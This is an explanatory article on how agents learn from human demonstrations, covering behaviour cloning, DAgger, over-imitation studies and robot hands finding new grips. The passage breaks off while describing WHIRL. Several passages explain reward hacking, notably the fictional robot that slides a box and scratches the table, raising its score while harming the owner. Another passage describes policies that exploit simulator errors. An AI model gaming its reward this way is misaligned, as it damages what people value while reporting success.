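# Learning by observation in AI agents: copying human demonstrations and finding methods the demonstrators did not use

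## How an agent learns from watching people

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (such as a robot, a game-playing program, or software that operates a computer) learns a skill from records of someone else performing it. Engineers have used it for self-driving cars, helicopter flight and video games. The basic training of a language model, predicting the next piece of human text, has the same mathematical form. Imitation learning is practical because a person can pick up a mug in front of a camera in two seconds, but it is hard to write a scoring rule that would teach a computer to pick up mugs properly.

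In most projects, developers want the agent to do what the people it watched did. Some agents still find a method that none of those people used, and occasionally that method is better by a measure the people would accept. How far an agent can depart from the demonstrations depends largely on how its developers train it.

### Behaviour cloning

A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action from what it observes. The rule is now usually a neural network, and it is usually written π(a|s), the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s. A *demonstration* is a recording of a person or program, called the *demonstrator*, doing the task. The fullest demonstrations pair each situation with the action the demonstrator took in it. Robotics groups often collect these pairs by *teleoperation*, in which a person steers the robot directly, so the recorded actions are the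 robot's own.

*Behaviour cloning* trains the policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation. With N recorded pairs, training minimises this quantity, the loss:

L(π) = (1/N) Σ −log π(aᵢ|sᵢ)

Each pair adds a penalty that depends on the probability the policy gave to the action the demonstrator took. The penalty is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9, about 2.3 for a probability of 0.1, and infinite for a probability of zero.

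The formula has no term for how good the action was. Suppose that at one junction the recorded drivers turned left 70 times and right 30 times, and that left is quicker. If the policy turns left with probability p, the average penalty at that junction is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.7, so a perfect clone takes the slower road three times in ten. Always turning left would be better driving, but its penalty would be infinite. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows more generally that minimising this penalty amounts to estimating the probability distribution of the demonstrator's entire runs. The estimate approaches that distribution as demonstrations accumulate, provided that the network can represent the demonstrator's policy. A perfect clone therefore gets the demonstrators' average result. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning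 Era*, a survey by Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), likewise concludes that imitation learning does not generally aim to outperform the expert, and that the exceptions add some further mechanism.

Real clones do not reproduce the demonstrators' behavior exactly. A developer can make the policy always take its most probable action. At the junction above, that policy would beat the average driver, but only because the majority happened to be right. Other developers fit the policy by squared error, which yields the average of the recorded actions. If half the drivers pass a post on the left and half on the right, the average steering angle points at the post. No driver demonstrated that action, so an action can be new without being good.

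The policy's input also matters. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, describe recordings in which people make a simulated robot open a drawer. The people pause for several steps at the handle, perhaps to make sure of the grip, and then pull. The scene hardly changes during the pause, so a policy that uses only the current observation cannot represent "wait a while, then pull". Instead, it learns to either wait or move at each step, each with some probability. Sometimes the arm moves too early and reaches a position that none of the recordings covered.

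### Why small errors grow

The drawer example shows a general problem. A cloned policy trains on situations the demonstrator reached, but it runs in situations produced by its own earlier actions. After one mistake, it may be in a situation the demonstrator never reached, where its training gives little guidance and another mistake is more likely.

The classic statement is in Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Let T be the number of steps in the task and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the policy picks a different action from the demonstrator's, averaged over the situations the demonstrator visits. Write J(π) for the policy's expected total cost and J(π*) for the demonstrator's. Then

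J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

The bound grows with the square of the number of steps, T, because a first slip can occur at any of T steps and, in the worst case, makes every later step, up to T of them, go wrong. With one error in a thousand, a task of 100 steps can incur up to 10 units of extra cost, and a task of 200 steps up to 40. If slips did no further damage, the figures would be 0.1 and 0.2. For some tasks the extra cost does grow with the square, so a better proof cannot remove the square from this bound.

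Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy that they named DAgger, for "dataset aggregation":

1. Record the demonstrator and clone a first policy from the recordings.
2. Run that policy and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the demonstrator which action they would take in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, train a new policy on everything collected so far, and return to step 2.

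After enough rounds, the learned policy falls short of the demonstrator by at most about uTε. Here T is the task's length, ε is now the error on situations the learned policies reach, and u is the most that one wrong action can worsen the result if the demonstrator takes over right after it. If the demonstrator can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u stays small and the shortfall grows in proportion to T.

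The team tried this on a kart-racing game with a human demonstrator, on a track that floats in space, and counted falls per lap. Plain cloning did not improve as the person drove more laps, because the laps were all alike and a good driver rarely has to get back from the edge. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen. In a second test, on Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program with access to the game's internal state, and the team measured distance travelled. The cloned Mario often got stuck against obstacles, because the planner always jumped well before reaching them and so never showed how to get unstuck. DAgger fixed much of this by collecting the planner's choices in those positions. It does not make an agent better than its demonstrator, though, because every label in the enlarged dataset is still the demonstrator's choice.

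Later work has changed the picture in both directions. Foster and colleagues showed that the square is partly a product of scoring errors step by step. If the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, and one network serves for all steps, then cloning with the logarithmic loss above needs a number of demonstrations that grows only in proportion to T, and asking for fresh labels brings no general improvement. For demonstrators who vary, the number can still grow with T². People vary, so the happier result covers them only in part. (The experiments on control tasks that support the theory used trained programs as demonstrators.)

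A cloned policy for a robot arm can do worse than the classic bound suggests. The arm's commands are continuous quantities, so the clone is always slightly off, and the arm's own motion can magnify the deviation. Lazzati and colleagues prove that in some smooth, deterministic systems the shortfall grows like 2ᵀ times the error. The usual remedy in 2026 is *action chunking*, in which the policy predicts a short sequence of actions from one observation and the robot carries out several of them before the policy takes in a new one. On a benchmark of 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, chunking raised the average success rate from 68.9% to 89.2%. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that in stable systems, where disturbances die away on their own, fairly short chunks keep the accumulated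 error limited however long the task runs.

Lazzati and colleagues tested whether chunking works because the policy makes fewer decisions. Their policy chose a new action at every step but used an observation several steps old, and it still reached 94.0% on the same tasks. They attribute this to the older observations dating from before much error had built up. On a harder task, hanging up a tool, the delayed policy reached 51.6% and chunking reached 75.2%. They attribute the remaining gap to an averaging effect among the many predictions that a chunked policy learns. All of these gains are in how reliably a policy copies people who had succeeded.

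### Recordings without actions

In *learning from observation*, an agent learns from recordings that show what happened but not which actions produced it. For example, a video of a person folding a shirt shows the shirt and the hands, but it contains no motor commands, let alone ones that would suit a robot. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis count the rise of this approach among the field's most significant recent trends.

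One approach is to fill in the actions missing from the recording. The agent tries out its own actions and learns which ones lead from one situation to the next. It then uses that knowledge to guess an action for each step of the recording, and cloning proceeds as before. Another approach leaves the actions blank and trains the agent to bring about the same sequence of situations by whatever actions work. The second approach matters more for finding new methods, because the demonstration sets the sequence of situations and the agent has to find its own way between them. The agent may have no alternative when the *embodiment gap* is wide, meaning that its body differs greatly from the demonstrator's.

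### Rewards, given and inferred

*Reinforcement learning* needs no demonstrator. The developers write a *reward*, a number that the agent receives as it acts, and training adjusts the policy by trial and error to increase the expected total reward. Actions that led to more reward than usual become more probable, and the others become less probable. Nothing in this procedure favours human ways of doing the task, so the agent can outperform the best person if the reward is right and it has enough practice, often thousands or millions of steps. But because the agent is free to use any method and the reward only approximates what people want, it can also score well in a way that the developers would have ruled out had they thought of it, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Many developers clone human behaviour first and then improve the clone by reinforcement learning.

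*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the reward a demonstrator seems to have been pursuing from their behaviour. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe this as learning why an expert acts in a certain way, whereas cloning learns how. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then use the inferred reward to find a policy that suits a different body or a different room, and that policy may collect more of the reward than the demonstrator did. However, many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, and a detour in a recording may be a mistake or something the person cared about. Extra information, such as a ranking of the demonstrations from worst to best, narrows the choice.

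### Movements, effects and goals

"The agent copied the person" can mean several things, and psychologists who compare children with apes have some of the clearest terms for them. Carpenter and Call, in *Comparing the imitative skills of children and nonhuman apes*, distinguish the demonstrator's actions, the results of those actions, and the goal behind them. Copying only the actions is called *mimicry*, while reproducing the result by one's own means is called *emulation*. An observer can also copy only the goal, even when the demonstrator never reached it.

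An experiment by Andrew Meltzoff, which Carpenter and Call recount, distinguishes the three. Children of 18 months watched an adult try to pull apart a toy dumbbell and fail because the adult's hands slipped off the ends. Copying the movement would have meant letting their own hands slip off, and copying the effect would have meant leaving the dumbbell intact. Instead, the children pulled the dumbbell apart as often as children who had watched the adult succeed.

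Any claim about *fidelity*, how closely a copy matches its demonstration, therefore has to state what the observer is comparing. If people lift a box and an agent slides it to the same place, the agent matches the effect closely but not the movement. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Mirroring without Overimitation*, built a robot system around this distinction. People wearing a force-sensing glove opened medicine bottles with child-safety locks. A two-armed Baxter robot, whose grippers cannot reproduce the motions of a human hand, then used whichever of its own actions came closest, in simulation, to the human pattern of forces on the bottle. The robot imitated the forces and the resulting changes in the bottle, but not the finger movements. Since then, developers have trained most large robot policies by the simpler method of cloning recorded robot actions.

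### The puzzle box

Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, studied when chimpanzees and children copy a step that does nothing. Their box had two holes. The top hole, behind a bolt, led only to a barrier. The front hole, behind a small door, led to a tube with a reward in it. A person struck the bolt with a metal tool, removed the bolt and pushed the tool into the top hole. The person then opened the door, pushed the tool into the front hole and drew out the reward. None of the steps at the top helped to get the reward. They made one version of the box in opaque plastic and another in clear plastic, through which an observer could see the tool hit the barrier.

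The subjects were 12 young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda and 16 children aged three and four at two Scottish nurseries. Each watched three demonstrations before a first attempt and one more before each of two further attempts, and then went through the same routine with the other box. Half of each group began with the opaque box. In a pilot study children had told the experimenter that they thought the game was about copying. In the main study the experimenter therefore told the children to do whatever they thought necessary to get the reward, and left the room. The measure was the share of all tool insertions that went into the useless top hole. The medians were:

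| Group | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees largely dropped the useless step once they could see that it was useless. Those who had started with the clear box mostly kept skipping the step when the box was opaque, so they seem to have carried over what they had learned. The clear walls made no significant difference for the children.

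The chimpanzees did pay attention to the demonstrator. The door could be lifted or slid open, and each subject saw only one method. Chimpanzees who had seen it lifted then lifted it in a median of 96% of their openings, compared with 33% for those who had seen it slid. For children, the figures were 100% and 0%. Two further tests showed that the chimpanzees usually chose a rake that could reach food over one that could not, and that they recognised a clear barrier as an obstacle. Horner and Whiten doubt that the children understood causes less well than the chimpanzees did. They think the children more likely paid closer attention to the person's actions and took them to be deliberate.

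Psychologists now call it *over-imitation* when an observer copies steps that they could see were unnecessary. In *Social Learning in the Real-World*, a study of people who did not know they were in an experiment, 84 of 100 observers performed some or all of the useless steps, compared with 18 of 121 people who had seen no demonstration. Adults did so about as much as children. Mackie and Huber (2024) also report over-imitation in pet dogs, in *Dogs with prior experience of a task still overimitate their caregiver*. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, a later review, still found no evidence of it in apes.

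Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues reviewed 54 studies in *‘Over-imitation’* and judged the habit of copying seemingly unnecessary steps flexible and normally useful, partly because people copy to learn conventions and get on with one another as well as to obtain rewards. Copying also preserves steps whose purpose is hidden. Many communities in Africa and South America cut, soak and dry cassava in a long sequence that removes its cyanide, with little understanding of why the sequence works. An observer who skipped the steps that looked pointless could poison their family. The chimpanzees could safely skip steps because the clear box let them see everything relevant.

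How much copying an experiment finds also depends on how the researchers score it. Marin, Richert and Fong (2026), in *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children's overimitation*, point out that common scoring schemes give the same mark to a child who taps a box once and a child who taps it five times, and don't record the child's grip or, in many cases, the order of the steps. The figures in the table have this limitation. They record which hole the tool entered, and chimpanzees naturally push sticks into holes, so the animals may have copied where to put the tool more than how to move it.

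A policy cloned from recordings of this demonstrator would keep putting the tool into the top hole, whether or not the box was transparent, because the step is in the data and the loss counts every departure from the data as an error. If the developers instead rewarded an agent for getting the treat out quickly and let it practise, it would probably drop the step. It would drop a step with a hidden purpose just as readily, unless the reward reflected that purpose. The same recording can therefore lead to a faithful routine or a shortcut, depending on whether the developers train the agent to match the actions or reward it for the result. Anyone assessing an agent that has learned from people needs to find out what it copied and what its training left it to choose.

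## A worked example: people lift a box and the agent slides it

Ten people each lift a box, carry it across a table and put it down. An agent with a robot arm learns from recordings of them and has to move the same box to the same place. It could lift the box too, or slide it. The example is fictional, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

Lifting takes 4 seconds. The box goes 20 cm up, about 67 cm across and 20 cm down at a steady speed. Lifting has a 2% chance of a drop, which does damage, although the box still arrives. Sliding skips the two vertical parts, so it takes 2.5 seconds, and the box never drops. Delivery adds 10 to the score, each second subtracts 1, and the damage from a drop subtracts 50.

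Sliding takes less force than lifting because the table carries the weight. To hold a 10 kg box in the air, an arm has to push upwards with about 98 newtons, the box's full weight. To slide it along the table, the arm only has to overcome friction, which is the weight multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the two surfaces. With a coefficient of 0.3, that is about 29 newtons. Sliding saves force and time more than it saves energy, since raising the box 20 cm and pushing it 67 cm against this much friction each take about 20 joules.

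Real sliding is less reliable than this. Stüber, Zito and Stolkin (2019) explain in their survey of robot pushing, *Let's Push Things Forward*, that a robot usually does not know how an object's weight is spread over the surface beneath it, so it cannot calculate the friction exactly. A pushed object may turn or topple when the robot needs it to slide straight.

### Four training objectives

Whether the agent lifts or slides depends on what its developers train it to do. Four possible objectives give these results:

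| Training objective | Lifting | Sliding | A well-trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the recorded actions | probability near 1 | probability near 0 | lifts |
| Keep the box on its recorded path (reward while the recorded box is 20 cm up) | 1 | 0.14 | lifts |
| Deliver the box quickly, without drops | 5 | 7.5 | slides |
| Deliver the box quickly, without drops or scratches | 5 | 3.5 | lifts |

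Behaviour cloning trains the agent to predict the recorded actions. All ten recordings begin with a lift, so training pushes the probability of sliding close to zero, however much faster sliding is. The risk of dropping the box doesn't affect training either, and there is an 82% chance that none of the ten recordings contains a drop.

Keeping the box on its recorded path is a form of learning from observation. At each moment the agent receives a reward of exp(−10d), where d is the distance in metres between its box and the recorded box's position at that moment. The formula simplifies one that *Crossing the Human-Robot Embodiment Gap* (Lum, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used to train a real robot hand. The reward is 1 when the two positions match. If the recorded box is 20 cm above the table and the agent's box is on the table directly below it, the reward is exp(−2), or about 0.14.

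The agent earns more reward for sliding the box near the start and the end, when the recorded box is close to the table. Over the full 4 seconds, sliding the box still earns only about a quarter as much as lifting it. Sliding faster would not help, because the box would be ahead of the recorded one. So this reward lets the agent choose its own arm movements but strongly discourages leaving the box on the table. If the developers measured only horizontal distance, sliding the box at the recorded pace would earn as much as lifting it.

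With a reward for quick delivery, the agent's score no longer depends on the recorded path. Lifting scores 10 − 4 − 0.02 × 50 = 5, and sliding scores 10 − 2.5 = 7.5. An agent that practises enough with this reward should end up sliding, provided it tries sliding at all. It could take a while to try sliding if its developers start it from a clone of the ten lifts, because the clone almost never slides.

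Now suppose that sliding scratches the table, that a scratch reduces the value to the owner by 4, and that the developers left scratches out of the reward. When the agent switches from lifting to sliding, the developers see its score rise from 5 to 7.5, but the value to the owner falls from 5 to 3.5. This is a small case of reward hacking. If the scratch reduced the value by less than 2.5, sliding would still be the better method. The choice depends on how much the owner minds scratches, and neither the recordings nor the reward includes that information.

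Some developers avoid the problem by writing the method into the reward. In *FMP* (2026), a project on humanoid robots, the reward for carrying a box advances in stages, and reaching the goal counts only after the box has risen 40 cm. A robot that slid the box would never complete the first stage. In *Equivariant Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2024), the demonstrator was a planning program, and the developers wanted a robot arm to push a block rather than lift it. They subtracted 0.1 from the reward at every step in which the arm changed the block's height by 5 mm. Rewards like these work when people already know which method they want, but they rule out better methods that nobody has thought of.

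### The closest real cases

The nearest documented case to this example is a robot that learned to drag a box without any demonstrations. *Learning a Whole-Body Pivot-Walking Gait for Heavy-Box Transport with a Humanoid* (Hidaka, Chen and Kawaharazuka, 2026) describes training a humanoid robot to move a box too heavy for its arms. People can move such a box by "walking" it, rocking it from one bottom corner to the other and turning it a little each time. The team first trained the robot in simulation with a reward mainly for moving the box forward. In five of six training runs, it learned to tilt the box and drag it. In the sixth, it learned an unstable push that repeatedly toppled the box.

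The team then added rewards for tilting the box and turning it from side to side, and the robot learned to walk it. When they cut the weight of these rewards by more than half, the robot drifted back towards dragging. They object to dragging partly because it can wear away the object and the floor, like the scratch in the fictional example.

The robot's dragging also differs from the example's sliding in how well it worked. With a 24 kg box, the robots that dragged steadily moved it at most 0.33 m in 20 seconds, while those that had learned to walk it moved it about 0.8 m. Dragging was therefore a poor way to earn even the original reward for forward movement, and the training runs ended with it only because they never found anything better. We can calculate from a reward which method would score highest, but training may not find it.

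In another case, people did provide demonstrations. *Object-Centric Residual RL for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real VLA Enhancement* (2026) starts with a policy trained on demonstrations and uses reinforcement learning in simulation to add corrections to its movements. A real robot using the corrected policy nudged a cube into an orientation that was easier to grasp, then picked it up. None of the demonstrations included the nudge, although the demonstrators had also lifted the cube.

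Other robots push things because people showed them how or programmed them to. The humanoid in *PushMimic* (2026) learned to push boxes from recordings of people pushing. In *Embracing Contact* (2019), programmers gave a simulated robot arm two ways to sort objects on a table, picking them up or sweeping them with its forearm. Allowing the sweeps cut the total time by 27.9% on average. The time saved in the fictional example is therefore plausible, although a sweep, unlike sliding a single box, can move several objects at once.

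### What ten lifts reveal

The recordings may contain information that the reward for quick delivery leaves out. Sliding seems much better, yet none of the ten people slid the box, perhaps because they were protecting the table. An agent that could infer this would avoid the scratch even though its developers had forgotten to mention it.

To draw conclusions like this, researchers need a model of how people choose. The usual one treats people as *noisily rational*: they tend to choose better options, but not always. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it in this form, here for options whose outcomes have a single value:

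P(option) = exp(β × value of the option) / Σ exp(β × value of each available option)

The sum runs over everything the person could have done. The number β measures how rational the person is. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains, a β of zero means the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person comes closer to always choosing the best option.

Take β = 1, and suppose at first that each person could slide the box as quickly as the agent can. If scratches do not matter, the probability that one person lifts is e⁵ / (e⁵ + e⁷·⁵), or about 0.076, and the probability that all ten lift is 0.076¹⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻¹². If scratches matter, sliding is worth 3.5, so the probability that one person lifts is about 0.82 and the probability that all ten lift is about 0.13.

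Ten lifts are thus about 20 billion times as probable if scratches matter as if they do not. Jeon and colleagues combine such figures with prior beliefs using Bayes' rule, which multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Even if the agent started with a one-in-a-million probability that scratches matter, it would end with a probability of more than 99.99%.

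That confidence depends heavily on the model. If β is 0.1, ten lifts are only about eight times as probable with the scratches as without them. The calculation also assumes that the ten people decided independently. If one instructor had taught them all to lift, the ten recordings would provide little more evidence than one.

The model's predictions also depend on how the researcher counts the options. *LESS is More* (2020) describes a person who can pass an obstacle on either side. With one equally good path on each side, the model predicts that the person goes left half the time. If the researcher counts three similar paths on the right, the prediction for the left drops to a quarter, although nothing about the person has changed. In the box example, counting sliding with the left hand, the right hand and both hands as separate options lowers the probability of ten lifts from 0.13 to 0.006,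 even if scratches matter.

### Other reasons to lift

The larger problem is that the calculation compared only two hypotheses. There are several other reasons why ten people might all lift a box.

One is the human body. Suppose a person has to lean awkwardly across the table to slide the box, which takes 6.5 seconds. Sliding is then worth 10 − 6.5 = 3.5 to that person even if it leaves no scratch. This is the same value as before, so the probability of ten lifts is again 0.13. But the agent's arm still takes only 2.5 seconds to slide the box. The two explanations give the recordings exactly the same probability, but the agent should lift the box if sliding leaves a scratch and slide it if people lift only because sliding is awkward for them.

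The people may also never have thought of sliding. In that case, lifting was the only option they considered, and the probability of ten lifts is 1. Jeon and colleagues warn that a researcher does not observe the options a demonstrator had in mind, and that a wrong guess about them can lead to a wrong conclusion about the reward.

People sometimes slide things. *Unified Representation of Pre-Grasp Strategies for Object Manipulation*, by Kappler, Chang and colleagues, describes informal filming of people moving books, CDs and a stapler on a table. The people tended to slide objects that were out of reach or awkward to grasp. The paper also mentions sliding a credit card to the edge of a table to pick it up and pulling a heavy box close before lifting it. Ackerman's *IEEE Spectrum* article *Robots Learn to Push Heavy Objects With Their Bodies, Just Like You* (2015) describes people shoving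 crates with a shoulder, a hip or their back. The ten people would therefore know that boxes slide, but if the box is close, light and easy to hold, nothing about it prompts them to consider sliding it.

Habit would have a similar effect. Someone who always lifts boxes will lift this one with a probability close to 1, whatever the alternatives are worth. The noisily rational model handles habits badly because it treats a poor choice as a random slip, and random slips rarely repeat ten times in a row. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) therefore proposes a model that allows for systematic mistakes. This model predicted human behaviour better in the paper's experiments, but it does not show whether a particular regularity is a mistake.

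Including these explanations changes the conclusion. Suppose someone starts by considering four explanations equally likely: scratches, the human body, habit, and never having thought of sliding. Ten lifts have a probability of 0.13 under each of the first two and about 1 under each of the last two. After the ten recordings, the probability of the scratch explanation falls from 25% to about 6%. The same evidence that made scratches nearly certain now counts against them, because ten lifts are much more likely if people lift out of habit or never thought of sliding.

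### Why more recordings would not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that watching more people is not enough for the agent to infer what they want. They split a person into a reward, which is what the person wants, and a *planner*, which is how the person turns wants into actions. They then assume that the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so more watching would add nothing.

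Even then, any reward is compatible with the behaviour, because some planner would turn that reward into those actions. For instance, a person who lifts every box may value lifting and choose well, want nothing in particular and lift regardless, or hate lifting and always choose the worst option. The behaviour does not rule out the last two explanations, though they sound absurd.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation also fails, because some of the absurd explanations are among the simplest, doing little more than restating the behaviour. A realistic account of what a person wants, including the person's biases, is more complicated. An observer therefore needs some assumptions about how people plan that do not come from the behaviour. People make such assumptions about one another all the time, and they often agree on who is being irrational.

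Modest assumptions about how people plan can make it easier to work out what they want. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) assumes that a person plans in the same way across several tasks and does so reasonably well. The same idea suggests a test for the box. Someone could cover the table with a thick cloth that prevents scratches but still lets the box slide easily, and record the ten people again. If they had lifted the box to protect the table, most of them should now slide it. If they had lifted it out of habit, or because sliding was awkward or had never occurred to them, they would probably go on lifting. Methods that infer constraints such as "do not scratch the table" from demonstrations need similar assumptions, and in this case it would be easier to ask the owner.

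## Robot hands that found their own grip

Several research groups have trained real robots with a reward for keeping an object on its recorded path, like the reward in the fictional box example. They do this largely because of the embodiment gap. A robot hand may have fewer and thicker fingers than a person's, or just two flat jaws, so a robot that copied the person's finger movements exactly would often drop the object. With practice, some robots have found grips that the person in the video never used.

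### From one video to a real hand

Lum and colleagues, at Stanford University, built a system named Human2Sim2Robot that learns each task from a single video of a person. Their robot is an industrial arm with an Allegro hand, which has a thumb and three fingers and is much larger than a human hand. Training has five steps:

1. The researchers scan the table and the object with phone apps and build a copy of the scene in a physics simulator, which takes a few minutes.
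2. They film one demonstration with a camera that also measures depth. Vision software estimates the object's position and orientation in every frame.
3. Other software estimates the pose of the person's hand. The researchers use only one hand pose, from shortly before the object starts to move. They fit the robot's hand to it by lining up the middle knuckle and then the fingertips.
4. A policy practises in the simulator by reinforcement learning. Each attempt starts close to the fitted hand pose, and the reward depends only on how well the object follows its path in the video.
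5. The trained policy controls the real robot, with no further training.

The simulator runs 4,096 copies of the robot at once on a single graphics processor. Training takes 5 to 24 hours, during which the copies accumulate more than a year of practice in total. Because nobody knows the exact weight and friction of the real objects, the simulator varies these and other properties by up to 30%. It also shoves the object at random. As a result, the policies learn to recover from slips and try again, even though the video contains no slips.

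### A reward that ignores the fingers

The reward at each moment t is

rₜ = exp(−α Σᵢ ‖T_goal kᵢ − T_obj kᵢ‖)

Here T_obj is the object's current position and orientation, and T_goal is its position and orientation at the matching moment of the video. The kᵢ are three *anchor points*, imaginary points fixed to the object, each 20 cm from its origin along a different axis. The formula adds up the distances between where the anchors are and where they should be. The constant α, which the team set to 10, determines how quickly the reward falls as that sum grows.

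The anchors allow a single number to cover both position and orientation. If the object is 5 cm out of place but correctly turned, all three anchors are 5 cm off, so the errors add up to 0.15 m and the reward drops from 1 to about 0.22. If the object is in the right place but twisted by 10 degrees about one axis, the anchor on that axis does not move and the other two are each about 3.5 cm off, so the reward is about 0.5. The same twist would lower the reward more if the anchors were farther from the object. For an object that looks the same however far it has spun, such as a plate, the researchers can remove the anchors that spinning would move.

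The formula doesn't refer to the fingers, so the policy earns the same reward whichever finger moves the object. It constrains the object much more tightly, and an attempt ends if the three distances add up to more than 25 cm, an average of about 8 cm per anchor. The comparison also follows the timing of the video, so moving faster earns no extra reward, as in the box example.

The team also tested whether copying more of the person's hand movements would help. They added a second reward for keeping the robot's fingertips near the person's throughout the task, but the policy learned more slowly and ended up no better. Another version, in which the robot replayed the person's hand movements and learned only corrections to them, did much worse. Lum and colleagues blame inaccurate estimates of the hand's pose, which are hard to avoid when the object hides some of the fingers.

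They ran these comparisons in simulation on one task, so the last result may not hold generally. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey of the field, covers DexH2R, a system that also learns corrections to converted human hand movements. DexH2R's developers reported a 40% gain over earlier methods.

### Tests on the real robot

Lum and colleagues tested seven tasks on the real robot, running each ten times. In the simpler tasks, the robot pushed a snack box or a plate across the table, tipped the snack box onto its side against a fixed box, or lifted a pitcher by the handle and held its spout over a saucepan. The others were sequences, such as lifting a plate and putting it in a dish rack, and the robot got partial credit for finishing some steps.

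The researchers compared their policies with three other ways of using the same video:

| Method | How it uses the video | Lead of Human2Sim2Robot, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | repeats the person's hand movements, converted for the robot | 67 |
| Object-aware replay | does the same, but shifts the movements to suit the object's starting position | 55 |
| Behaviour cloning | trains on 30 computer-generated variations of the converted movements | 68 |

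Lum and colleagues report the leads with a percent sign, but the figures make sense only as percentage points because plain replay failed on most of the tasks.

The comparison with behaviour cloning is weak evidence about cloning in general, because all 30 training examples for the cloned policy came from one imperfect estimate of one person's hand movements. A policy cloned from many hours of careful teleoperation might have done far better. The tests also covered only starting positions within a few centimetres of the object's place in the video. They show that with only one video and a hand unlike the demonstrator's, practice with the object's path as the reward worked much better than converting the person's movements. They compare the robot only with other robot policies, not with the person, who had no trouble with any of the tasks.

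### The plate

The hardest task began with a plate lying flat on the table beside the fixed box. The plate was too large for the hand to grasp directly in that position. In the video, the person tipped it up against the side of the box, lifted it and put it in the rack. They raised the plate with the ring and little fingers before changing to a proper grip.

The Allegro hand has no little finger, which made the demonstrator's choice of fingers impractical. The reward didn't specify which fingers to use, so the robot could find an alternative by trial and error. It learned to pivot the plate with its ring finger and, once the plate was off the table, to clip it between its index and middle fingers, a grip nobody had shown it.

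The new grip's only advantage was that this robot hand could use it. Lum and colleagues do not claim that it was better than the person's grip, and the thin plate still slipped easily out of the robot's hand. They also found that in intricate tasks like this one, small differences in the starting hand pose could lead to very different strategies. The grip therefore depended partly on the starting pose, and a different pose might have led to a better grip.

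A further experiment shows how much the robot still depended on the person's demonstration. The researchers trained policies in simulation with a reward for the plate's final position alone. These policies tried to move the plate straight through the air to its target, failed to pick it up and never learned to tip it against the box. Tipping the plate first would have meant a long period of low reward, and the policies did not explore that far. Policies rewarded for following a direct line from start to finish failed in the same way. When the researchers kept only occasional points from the person's path, the policy learned the task, but more slowly and with jerky movements.

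The person supplied the idea of using the box as a wall, and the robot found which fingers to use. Without the person's path, the robot had the same difficulty as the humanoid that ended up dragging its heavy box. *Learning Object-Centric Motion Priors from Human for Robotic Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports that a policy needed far more practice to learn a grasping task when a similar object-following reward was removed.

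The starting hand pose also mattered. The robot did much worse on the plate task when it began in a resting position or with its hand 20 cm farther away. Starting with the palm 5 cm above the plate also failed to produce a successful policy, because grasping from above is a poor way to begin this task.

A robot can find tricks like these without a demonstration if its practice starts from varied enough situations. Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues used no human demonstrations in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their program generated thousands of starting situations in a simulator. The gripper might start far from the object, just touching it, or already holding it in the air, or the object might start almost in its final place. The reward was the same for every task and did not specify a method.

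One of their simulated robots had to put a drawer into a cabinet. It flipped the drawer over repeatedly and pushed it in without ever taking a firm hold of it. Another picked up a table leg, pressed it against the table to get a better grip and then screwed it into its hole. Like tipping the plate, pressing the leg against the table uses a nearby surface to make up for a limited hand. The failure in the plate experiment is therefore evidence about practice in which every attempt begins near the same hand pose, not about what reinforcement learning can discover in general.

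### Methods that work only in the simulator

A policy trained in a simulator can learn to exploit the simulator's errors, such as inaccurate friction for the table and the fixed objects. This was a common cause of failure when Lum and colleagues ran their policies on the real robot. If the simulated table is more slippery than the real one, for example, a policy might learn to slide a plate along with a light touch, earn nearly full reward in the simulator, and then fail to move the real plate. The other common cause of failure was that the vision software lost track of the object when something blocked the camera's view.

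This resembles reward hacking, but the error is in the simulated physics, so correcting the reward would not help. The reward is for moving the plate correctly, and in the simulator the plate does move correctly. Varying the friction during practice makes such methods less likely, because a method must then work across the whole range to earn a high reward. It does not protect against errors in properties the researchers did not think to vary. A method that no person has demonstrated is especially suspect here, because there is no recording of it working in the real world.

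### Judging the scene instead of the movement

Bahl, Gupta and Pathak (2022) describe an earlier system, WHIRL, in *Human-to-Robot Imitation in the Wild*. They built it at Carnegie Mellon University for a wheeled robot with one arm, which practised on real household equipment instead of in a simulator. Software used a video of a person to estimate where their hand first touched the object, how it moved and where it let go. The robot followed a converted version of that path, then tried variations on it.

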